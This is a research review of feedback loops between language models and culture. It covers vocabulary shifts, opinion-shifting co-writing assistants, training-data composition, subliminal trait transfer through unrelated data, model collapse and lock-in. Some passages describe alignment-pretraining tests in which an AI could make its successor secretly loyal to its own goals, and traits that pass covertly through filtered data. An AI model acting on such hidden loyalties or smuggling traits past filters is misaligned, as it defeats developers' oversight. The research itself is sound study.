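Most of this evidence comes from English, and much of it from science and technology. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) covers a far wider range of writers, using a large archive of online news. For each language, Juzek gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from before ChatGPT and had it complete them. Juzek compared its endings with the real ones to find the 20 words the model overused most, then checked whether those words had become more common in the news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024.

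Words that the model overuses had become more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of comparison words, which the model uses about as often as people do, fell by 4.5%. The rise was 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German. The model also overused similar words across unrelated languages. In 24 of them, for example, it overused verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight".

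So the shift extends beyond English. But the study can't show how far journalists' own vocabulary has changed, since some of them presumably use models to draft or edit their articles. Juzek also couldn't check whether the archive drew on the same mix of news sites in each period. A change in that mix may be why the words became much rarer in a few languages, including Persian (down 33.2%) and Japanese (down 29.9%). In ten languages with longer records, the use of many of the words had been rising slightly before 2022 and then rose faster, which is consistent with amplification. Juzek describes the findings as correlational.

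### From words to views

Someone can say "mug" instead of "cup" without committing to an opinion. The daughter who wrote about her father's boundaries took something more significant from the model, an idea about what matters in a family. She could have expressed that idea without using any of the words on these lists.

The clearest evidence that models can shift views comes from co-writing experiments, in which a model suggests continuations as a person writes. In an experiment published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards, often without their noticing.

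In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) re-examined the recordings of those writing sessions to see how this happens. They had complete records for 1,291 people, including 462 who wrote without AI. They sorted the assistant's suggestions and the people's own text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or keeping in touch with friends. People whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without AI, while those whose assistant was positive about it wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without AI.

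Some of this was the assistant's text, since about 31% of people's essays came from suggestions they accepted. But the suggestions also seem to have affected what people typed themselves. When at least one suggestion mentioned a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. In the words people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed, so someone who had begun writing about addiction was more likely to see suggestions about addiction. The differences between the groups are better evidence, because the researchers decided which slant each person's assistant had. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal".

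They also asked 19 new people to write with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while playing back a recording of the session. A suggestion tended to appear just as the writer paused to think. Many writers then decided whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought, and they often kept it if it seemed true enough. One had planned to dwell on the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because, "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Writers then added their own examples and phrasing, which made the borrowed point feel like theirs. Even rejected suggestions could influence an essay, because some writers set out to argue against them. Most still felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, although they could only accept or reject the ideas the assistant had shown them.

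This result is closer than the vocabulary studies to the kind of influence that matters for model values, but it is still far from a change in a society's values. The researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided, on a single topic that many people may not feel strongly about. An ordinary assistant's slant is usually milder, but people encounter it far more often, and nobody has shown how the two effects compare. People who are slightly more opposed to social media just after writing an essay may also return to their earlier view within a week.

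Evidence for a lasting change in a whole population's values is much weaker than evidence for a change in vocabulary. None of these studies measured such a change in values. Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking might spread as words do, and Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" through repeated exposure.

Part of the reason is that values are harder to count than words. Researchers can search a million transcripts for "meticulous" and compare its frequency with that of words that used to follow the same trend. An emphasis on boundaries has no fixed wording, and therapists, friends and social media may also be encouraging it.

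Values may not spread as easily as words do. People have little reason to resist a word like "mug", but they may have strong reasons to resist a new view of what they owe their parents, and relatives who will argue with them about it. On the other hand, people were able to drop "delve" because they had learned to associate it with ChatGPT, and they have no such cue when someone has put a moral idea into their own words.

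## Do later models take on values from AI-shaped text?

A model can take on values from text that earlier models wrote, even when that text makes up only about 1% of its training data. But the experiments that show this most clearly used documents that all promoted the same values, and AI-shaped text on the web is much more mixed. The effect of AI-shaped text on a later model depends on which text reaches the training set and on what post-training does.

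### From the crawl to the training set

Suppose a model writes a blog post about caring for ageing parents, and Common Crawl saves it. A developer building a training set extracts the main text, then runs spam filters, which a fluent post will probably pass. A filter that favours well-linked sites would remove more AI text, since Visokay and colleagues found less of it on those sites.

Next, the developer removes duplicates. The software usually looks for matching wording, so it deletes copies of the post but keeps other posts that make the same point in different words. It therefore does little to reduce the similarity in meaning that Dolezal and colleagues found among AI sites.

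The developer also decides how much of each source to use. Many add books and scientific papers to the web text, along with text they have had a model write. An invented mixture shows how this can change the AI share. Half of the training text comes from the web, where 24% is AI text. Another 30% is older, curated text with no AI text in it, and the last 20% is synthetic text that the developer made on purpose:

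0.5 × 24% + 0.3 × 0% + 0.2 × 100% = 32%

The AI share of this training set is a third higher than the web's, although only half the text came from the web. The total would be about 26% AI text if that half came entirely from the best-linked sites (11.6% AI text), and about 34% if it came entirely from the worst-linked sites (27.5%). Adding synthetic text affects the total more than the choice of websites does.

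The next step is training, which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe for a fairly small model in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained the model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a stage called midtraining, which adds higher-quality text. Post-training used 2.15 million sample conversations, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The blog post could appear in the first two stages but would have no direct part in post-training.

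### Three routes from one model to the next

An earlier model's leanings can reach a later model through AI text on the web, human writing influenced by AI, or synthetic data that developers make for training.

In the invented mixture, AI text on the web supplies 12 of the 32 percentage points, and synthetic data supplies the other 20. Model-influenced human writing is counted as part of the human web text, which makes up another 38% of the training set.

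If a developer trains its next model on synthetic data, such as a million sample answers written by its current model, an emphasis on boundaries could grow from one model to the next without anyone outside the company reading anything about boundaries. Someone who compared the two models might wrongly conclude that the public had changed its mind.

### Training on text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether reading about AI changes how a model behaves in the role of an AI. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the text. Others trained on ordinary web text plus extra documents about AIs that face a dilemma and behave either well or badly. Language models wrote these documents in the style of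 news articles, research papers and film plots. The documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

The team then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one good and one bad. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad answer. For 2,671 of the questions, the extra documents covered similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.

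| Text about AI in training | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on questions without them | Score on questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
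| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |

A model trained on ordinary web text chose bad answers 45% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had little overall preference for good answers. Adding documents about good behaviour to its training data cut the rate to 9%. The rate fell just as sharply on questions without matching documents, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers.

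Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the score from 45% to 31%. This test is closer to what happens in the loop, because the removed text was ordinary web writing that nobody had designed to influence a model.

Much of the effect survived when all the models went through the same post-training. The gap between models trained on ordinary web text and those trained with added examples of good behaviour shrank from 36 points to 22.

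When the team added documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining, the model ended up better behaved after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. When the team added such documents only at the end, the model ended up worse, at 46%. So a finished model doesn't reliably take on more of a view when more of it appears in the pretraining text.

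These results don't transfer neatly to values in general. The documents describe how AIs behave, and the test asks the model to act as an AI. A forum post about a daughter and her father isn't about AI, so it may have less effect on the model's answers. The documents were also unusually concentrated, and the results were much weaker when the team instead used rewritten novels with kindly AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The scenario documents also made little difference to broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

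The results also don't show how much pretraining would matter at a large company. The team trained only one model per condition, and its post-training left out several methods that leading developers use. OLMo 3, a publicly available model of about the same size, scored 15% on the same test without being trained on the special documents, so other training choices can have a comparable effect.

There is some evidence about ordinary political values. In *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) asked GPT models about sensitive political topics in different languages. The answers were more conservative in Polish and more liberal in Swedish, matching the politics of the societies that speak them. Walker and Timoneda attribute the difference to the training data. They didn't train any models, so the evidence is less direct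 than a training experiment would be, but it suggests that models can pick up a society's views from what its people write.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also pass between models through data that has no obvious connection to it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy never saw the instruction about owls, yet it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

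Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25,800 number sequences from a model with a preference for cats. When training could change all of a model's parameters, the model named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time. The figure was 87% when they trained only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter, a common and cheap way to fine-tune.

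In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded that the effect is a by-product of such adapters (LoRA is the usual method for training them). They also found it fragile. One model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 13% when the test left them out.

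But calling the transfer an "artefact" seems too strong. Feng and colleagues found that other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point also strengthened the transfer, as did adding more distinct examples. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a trait to transfer in a small model even while training all of its parameters.

The web mixes the output of many models, so transfer between different models matters more there. Tang and colleagues found that traits can pass between different models, but usually only weakly. They compared each trained model with control models that had learned from unbiased numbers. When the teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in their starting parameters and the order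 of their pretraining data, only 19% of students did, typically by 0.8 points. Between two model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A preference for owls corresponds to a pattern in a model's internal activity, and part of that pattern is specific to each model. The teacher's numbers carry traces of the teacher's version of the pattern, which a different model is less likely to pick up.

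*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can end up with a trait that is related to its teacher's but different, such as a preference for another colour. A developer who tested only for the teacher's trait could miss the student's.

Traits pass between model families more easily in ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a model fond of, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and researchers removed every answer that seemed to show this fondness. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. Later work found that people could often spot traces of the fondness in those answers, so the filters had probably missed some content that expressed it.

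Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a concern for synthetic data, where a developer may train a new model on the output of a closely related one. It probably matters much less for the daughter's forum reply, which repeats the model's idea but not its wording. A later model can still learn that idea from what the reply says.

### Losing quality and changing values

The best-known worry about training on AI text is model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each one trains on the output of the previous one. Any sample of a model's output will miss some of the rare things the model could have written. The next model never learns them, and the losses add up with each generation. Research reviewed in *SynthSentry* (2026) describes this loss as cutting off the rare end of the distribution of text.

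Critics replied that developers don't throw away their old data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) summarises work showing that training stays stable when developers add new real data in each round, or keep earlier data and add to it. That largely answers the fear that models will decay into nonsense, though Dolezal and colleagues note that it's still unclear how the problem develops when many different models train on one another's text.

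A model's values can change while its quality holds steady. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models whose own output was added to their training data. When the models generated text by a method that favours likely wording, their output was less toxic than the original data, and the toxicity of later output fell. Most people would welcome that change, but it was still a drift in something like a value, and a test for only broken sentences or lost facts would miss it.

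### When people choose what the next model learns

Later models learn from the outputs that people choose to publish, not from everything a model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs chosen this way pushes it towards whatever people prefer, much as preference optimisation would, but without anyone having to set it up.

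That proof assumes people's tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them change. In each round of their mathematical model, users see several outputs and tend to pick the one closest to their taste. The next model trains on a mixture of those picks and a fixed set of real data, called reference data:

share in the next model = (1 − η) × share in the reference data + η × share among users' picks

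Here η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' picks. After each round, users' tastes also move a little towards the new model's average output.

A simplified example, with tastes held fixed, shows the effect of the reference data. Suppose a model's answers about ageing parents stress boundaries half the time and duty half the time. Users see two answers, and when they get one of each, they choose boundaries 60% of the time. If p is the current share of answers about boundaries, the share among users' picks is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6. With no reference data, the share rises with each round of training, from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%, and continues towards 100%. If half the training data is reference data split evenly between the two framings, the share settles at about 55%.

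Wei and colleagues prove that when users' tastes can also change and there is no reference data, an output with a big enough early advantage takes over completely, and users' tastes settle on it. Which output takes over can depend on where the model and its users started. With enough reference data, there is only one stable outcome, whatever the starting point.

In the example, though, the reference data stops the drift at 55% and doesn't return the share to 50%. The share stays at 55% only if the reference data stays fixed, and new human writing may change. It can prevent collapse and still carry the model's influence back to the model. If people pick up the boundaries framing and it rises to 60% of the reference data, the model's share settles at about 65%.

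This work is mostly theoretical, and Wei and colleagues tested their results on small image and text models, not on real users. Their theory also assumes a single taste, while real people disagree widely. That disagreement may help, because *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that selecting outputs by several different preferences keeps a variety of them in circulation.

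### Does post-training cut the loop?

Even if pretraining data carries values from earlier models, post-training might overwrite them. Dolezal and colleagues expect that AI text on the web "will likely not" affect post-training, because that stage mostly uses newly generated data or data from interactive environments. They are right that blog posts won't be in that data, but a model often writes the newly generated part, so values from earlier models could still enter through it.

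Both fine-tuning datasets in *Value Drifts* contain answers that models wrote. Training on one of them, WildChat, made models more neutral across topics, not only on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat answers, tended to refuse such questions or answer them neutrally. If so, the new models picked up an older model's habit during fine-tuning, the stage that was supposed to prevent this.

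Developers also use models to label which of two responses is better, and this can introduce a bias even when nobody writes anything new. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts with an existing set of preference pairs and an instruction such as "You love owls". For each pair, it measures how much the instruction raises a model's probability of giving the preferred response rather than the rejected one, then keeps the pairs with the biggest increase. Training on those pairs can pass on the trait, although they all came from an ordinary dataset.

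Using human raters doesn't fully prevent this, because raters may pick up habits from the models they use, as Kolt and colleagues warned. If raters come to prefer answers about boundaries, as the picture-game players came to prefer the chatbot's words, preference optimisation will reward those answers. None of these studies tested whether real raters' moral judgements have shifted in this way.

Post-training can change a model's values a lot, but its effect seems to depend on what it targets. Tice and colleagues tested their models for deception and power-seeking, but the safety examples they used in post-training were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, and the effect of the pretraining documents survived. Walker and Timoneda found that GPT-4 was more liberal than GPT-3.5 and attribute the change to OpenAI's filtering, but the differences between languages remained.

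A developer that cares about its model's politics will probably write training examples about elections and abortion, but it is much less likely to write any about who should look after an elderly father. The new model's answer to that question will depend mainly on its pretraining text and the general style of answer that raters reward, and earlier models may have influenced both.

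## Has anyone observed the full loop between models and people?

Apparently no one has observed the full loop. A few studies have followed influence in both directions, and one laboratory experiment trained a system on people's judgements and then used it to influence new people. But none of them retrained a system on the judgements of real people it had influenced and then checked whether it influenced people further. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is only suggestive.

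Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They argue that the loop between people and language models leads to lock-in, a state in which some set of ideas or values becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. They look for support in a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real ChatGPT use.

### Counting the same evidence twice

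In the mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. Someone who averaged their measurements would get closer and closer to the right answer. But people also consult an AI, which combines everyone's current beliefs into one estimate and shares it with all of them.

Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief from an earlier round, so they count some of their own evidence twice. The AI then takes in these overconfident beliefs as new evidence, and its next estimate is even more overconfident.

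Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust, which here means how much of the other side's stated certainty each side accepts. With a trust of 1, a person takes the AI's certainty at face value. With a trust of 0.1, they treat its estimate as only a tenth as certain as stated. Qiu and colleagues prove that there is a tipping point:

(N − 1) × trust of the model in people × trust of people in the model = 1

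N counts the people and the AI together, so N − 1 is the number of people.

In an example with one AI and 100 people, trust is 0.09 in both directions. If each person starts with one unit of certainty, the AI takes in 100 × 0.09 = 9 units and passes 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 back to each person. That 0.81 becomes 0.66 on the next loop and 0.53 on the one after. As the returned certainty shrinks, new measurements outweigh it, and beliefs converge on the truth.

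With trust at 0.11, the AI takes in 11 units and passes back 1.21. That becomes 1.46 on the next trip and 1.77 on the one after. The echo now grows exponentially, while real measurements add certainty much more slowly. Early errors therefore outweigh everything people learn later, and the group settles on a wrong number with growing certainty.

If trust in each person stayed the same as the group grew, lock-in would look almost unavoidable, because the more people there are, the less trust it takes. With hundreds of millions of users, a tiny amount would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. Suppose the AI gives all 100 people a combined weight of 1, so that its trust in each of them is 0.01. The left side of the formula then equals people's trust in the AI, regardless of how many people there are, and it passes 1 only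 if they trust the AI more than themselves.

Training can also reduce the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to take account of where a report came from. In a simulated test, each of three rounds added a report derived from the AI and up to three simulated people repeating it, but no new evidence. The training reduced drift and two related kinds of error by 65 to 77% on average in one family of models, and by 79 to 91% in another. However, a developer can't easily apply this to the daughter's forum reply, because it carries no record of the model's influence.

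The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer and that people keep getting evidence about it. Nobody can measure what a daughter owes her father, so for questions of value like this one, Qiu and colleagues look for a loss of diversity, which they treat as an early sign of lock-in.

### A hundred simulated people

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues used opinions instead of an unknown number. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

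In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had seen the group's opinions, then updated their own. GPT-4.1 Nano played both the people and the authority. A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 as opposite extremes. On Ginsburg, the opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On every topic, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9.

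The instructions probably explain some of this. They required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, which left little room for compromise. They also required the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. A group with those instructions could easily end up at an extreme. It might also converge even if the authority's opinion never changed, because everyone keeps consulting the same authority. No one retrained the authority, which received the group's opinions in its prompt.

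A more general problem is that language models are poor stand-ins for people whose minds are changing. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK, matching each person with a simulated version. The people gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. None of the models reproduced the people's starting views, or how they changed their minds when the model had to supply the starting view. Qiu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from real opinions, but every later round started from opinions the model had written.

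In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models judging news headlines often showed effects in the same direction as people, but in some models the effects were much larger. Even a slight exaggeration could add up over 200 rounds.

Simulated people can also drift away from the middle without any authority. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and had them converse repeatedly. Few changed much between their first conversations and the full record, but many of those with moderate profiles ended up with more traditional values and put more emphasis on security. This makes it harder to attribute the extreme endings in the lock-in simulation to the loop.

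### What changed when ChatGPT changed

The third part of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses WildChat, the collection of real conversations that *Value Drifts* also used for fine-tuning. WildChat contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded over about a year on a website that gave access to the models.

Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "meditation". They arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups towards the root. To measure diversity, they considered random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest group containing both. The score is close to 1 if most pairs share only a broad group near the root, which means the messages cover very different subjects, and lower if most pairs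 share a small group. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

On these value-laden topics, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Across all topics, diversity fell for both. Users may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large difference on value-laden topics.

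A trend over a year could have many causes, so they also looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Suppose diversity had been falling by 0.001 a month and began falling by 0.004 a month on the day of a switch. A gradual change in who used the website would normally bend the curve gradually, so a sharp bend on that day would suggest that the switch caused it.

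On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches that the team could test. Most of the other measures also turned downwards at the first GPT-3.5 update. At the second, only two of the six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one showed an upward turn that was just short of significance.

The team then followed the heaviest 1% of users to check whether the falls were just due to different people using the website. This analysis covered 181 to 272 people, depending on the measure, and controlled for factors such as language and time. All six estimates suggested that a user's messages became less diverse after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Those two came from measures that the team considered secondary because they ignore how closely topics are related. On the main measure, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

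The weak results for individual users don't rule out a narrowing across the whole population. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a "diversity paradox" in which recommendation systems can widen the range of things each person chooses while making the population's choices less varied overall. Similarly, someone who asks ChatGPT about religion for the first time has broadened their own interests, even if they come away with the same ideas as everyone else who asked.

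The bigger problem is that a new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways besides having trained on text the old one influenced. It may give longer answers or refuse more questions. If it became more reluctant to discuss abortion, users might stop asking about abortion, and the range of value-laden topics would shrink even without a loop. A developer can also update a model's post-training without changing its pretraining text.

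To attribute the change to the loop, researchers would need to know that the new version trained on text influenced by the old one, that this text changed its answers, and that the changed answers narrowed what people wrote. WildChat shows only that a new version arrived and that the topics in users' messages changed. It doesn't show what those users believed, and a follow-up question often borrows its concepts from the model's last answer.

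Qiu and colleagues call this the first real-world evidence for such a loop, but they also describe it as early-stage and write that "we aren't yet certain why there are such drops". The more cautious description is better, because the timing gives some reason to think that model updates affected what people wrote, but very little reason to think that retraining on influenced text caused the drops.

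### Loops with real people

Laboratory experiments can follow each step more closely. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53% of all the sets.

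The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it called 65% of new sets more sad. It exaggerated the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. When a network can't predict individual answers well, it can still score better by favouring the more common one. In an extreme version, the team trained the network on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and it called every set more sad. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias, the network reproduced that bias without exaggerating it.

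A new group of 50 people then did the task. Working alone, they called 49.9% of the sets more sad. In the next phase, they gave their own answer each time and then saw the network's. The share rose to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had picked up its bias and weren't just copying individual answers.

When other people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow. When participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from another person, the bias grew, reaching 55.3% in the last block, but less than when they knew the answers came from an AI. So people were responding partly to the answers themselves and partly to the belief that an AI had given them.

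This is the clearest demonstration that a system trained on people's judgements can amplify their bias and pass it back to people. But the experiment stopped after one cycle. The researchers didn't train a new network on the second group's more biased answers, so they couldn't see whether the bias would keep growing. It might have levelled off, since people working alone became less biased with practice. The task was also about faces rather than values, and Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effect lasted.

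They came closer to testing social attitudes in an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. The commercial system influenced people in the study, but it had not learned from them.

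Influence from an AI can also correct people. In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and practising with an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people started with a bias towards stereotyped choices about men and women, and a simulated AI could strengthen or reverse that bias, depending on the bias the researchers had given the AI.

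Later work has tested whether an AI's influence persists after people stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, then classified more without it. Earlier research had found that people keep making the AI's mistakes in the second stage, and the new study found that a warning about AI error reduces this. But the gap between the stages was short, so this effect is still far from a lasting change in someone's values.

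What people learn from an AI can also pass to people who never used it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used chains of participants in which each generation learned a task by watching the one before. Some chains began with an AI's counterintuitive strategy, and the study reports that such discoveries can spread and survive. The columnist who borrowed the boundaries idea from a blog is a similar case. Unlike moral ideas, however, strategies in the task earn points, so people have an obvious reason to keep the better ones.

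Mixing people and models doesn't always reduce variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two experiments in mixed networks. In one, where participants revised one another's stories, AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced diversity and creativity better. The other, on the spread of opinions, gave preliminary evidence that mixed groups ended up less polarised. These results are another reason for caution about the lock-in simulation, which used a language model for every role.

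### Repeated retraining without real people

Other researchers have retrained models repeatedly without including people in the loop. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight open models for five generations on a shared pool of one another's text. The models drifted together towards a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and none began repeating itself. When human text made up a quarter or half of the pool, the models drifted in the same direction more slowly.

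The team also varied how much of the pool came from one model, Phi-2. When Phi-2 supplied 90% of the text, the other models came no closer to its text than when every model supplied an equal share. This mainly slowed the drift, which fell about two and a half generations behind. If something similar happens on the web, the company whose model writes the most text won't necessarily set the direction for everyone else. These were changes in style, however, and the experiment didn't include people who read the text and changed what they wrote in response.

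Simulations can represent people with equations or with other models. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, link human thinking, data quality and model ability in a small mathematical model. In it, growing reliance on AI can tip the system into a stable state with little diversity. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates a complete loop for recommendation systems, with retraining after each round of feedback, but uses language models in place of human users.

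| Study | People involved | How the system learns from them | Retraining after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, face experiment | Real | Training on their judgements | None |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | Simulated | Reading their opinions in a prompt | None |
| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Real | Unknown | New versions, but with unknown training text |
| *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* | Simulated | Training on their feedback | Every cycle |
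| Liu and Han | None | Not applicable | Five generations of training, with no people responding |

Each link therefore has some evidence behind it. Models have changed people's words and, at least briefly, their judgements, and text has changed the values of models trained on it. Sourati and colleagues use separate pieces of evidence like these to argue that the loop is making language and thought more uniform. It's reasonable to expect the links to connect sometimes, since developers train on recent human writing and some of the writers use models. But the strength of the whole loop depends on how much influence survives each step. If a model closes a tenth of the gap between people's writing and its own answers, and only a tenth of that shift reaches the next model, the returning influence is a hundredth of the original gap.

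The full loop is hard to measure in deployed systems. *Social Physics* notes that AI systems often change people's behaviour at scale without leaving an untreated group for comparison. Even when a loop is known to exist, its effects can remain uncertain. Developers retrain recommendation systems on what users click, but Qiu and colleagues found conflicting studies on whether these systems create echo chambers, and reviews of that research haven't settled the question.

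## Is causal priority still defined when models and culture shape each other?

Causal priority is still defined in some senses, but not in all. One of two connected things has causal priority if it is the cause and the other is the effect. Someone who says that models have priority over the culture in how people write about ageing parents could mean that models favoured setting boundaries before people did (priority in time), or that changing the models would change how people write (priority under intervention). They could also mean that the change originated with a developer and not with anything people were already writing, or that models contributed more to the change than the culture did.

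If a factory pollutes a river, the waste came first, stopping it would clean the water, and the pollution started at the factory. Claims like these are usually all true or all false when influence runs one way, but when models and culture shape each other, one can be true while another is false.

### The loop as two equations

Let M be how strongly models' answers about ageing parents favour boundaries over duty, and let C be how strongly people's own writing does. Suppose that

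M = 0.5C + u

C = 0.4M + v

The first equation describes training. A model picks up half of the culture's leaning, and u is what the developer adds through choices such as which answers its raters reward. The second equation describes people, who pick up 0.4 of the models' leaning, and v is everything else that influences them, such as therapists and self-help books. All the numbers are invented.

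This is a small cyclic causal model. Each equation describes one mechanism, and following the influences leads back to the starting point. If u and v are both 1, substituting the second equation into the first gives M = 0.2M + 1.5. The only solution is M = 1.875 and C = 1.75.

It may seem circular that M helps to determine C while C helps to determine M. But the equations leave out dates. A model can't learn from forum posts that nobody has written yet, and people can't respond to a model before its release. Suppose that in each round a developer trains a new model on the last round's writing, and people then use that model and write some more:

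M this round = 0.5 × C last round + u

C this round = 0.4 × M this round + v

The circle is now a chain. Say the developer adds one extra unit to u in a single round:

extra u (1) → M (+1) → C (+0.4) → M (+0.2) → C (+0.08) → M (+0.04) → C (+0.016) → …

Each addition to C is a fifth of the one before, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The additions sum to 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If the developer keeps the extra unit in place every round, C is 0.4 higher after one round, 0.48 higher after two, and eventually 0.5 higher.

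Economists argued about systems like this in the 1960s. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, treated an interdependent system as either an approximation to an underlying causal chain or a description of that chain at rest. Basmann (1963), in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, attributed to them the claim that a system can be causal only if it is "triangular", meaning that its equations can be ordered so that each variable depends only on earlier ones. He gave a counterexample, a model that was causal but not triangular.

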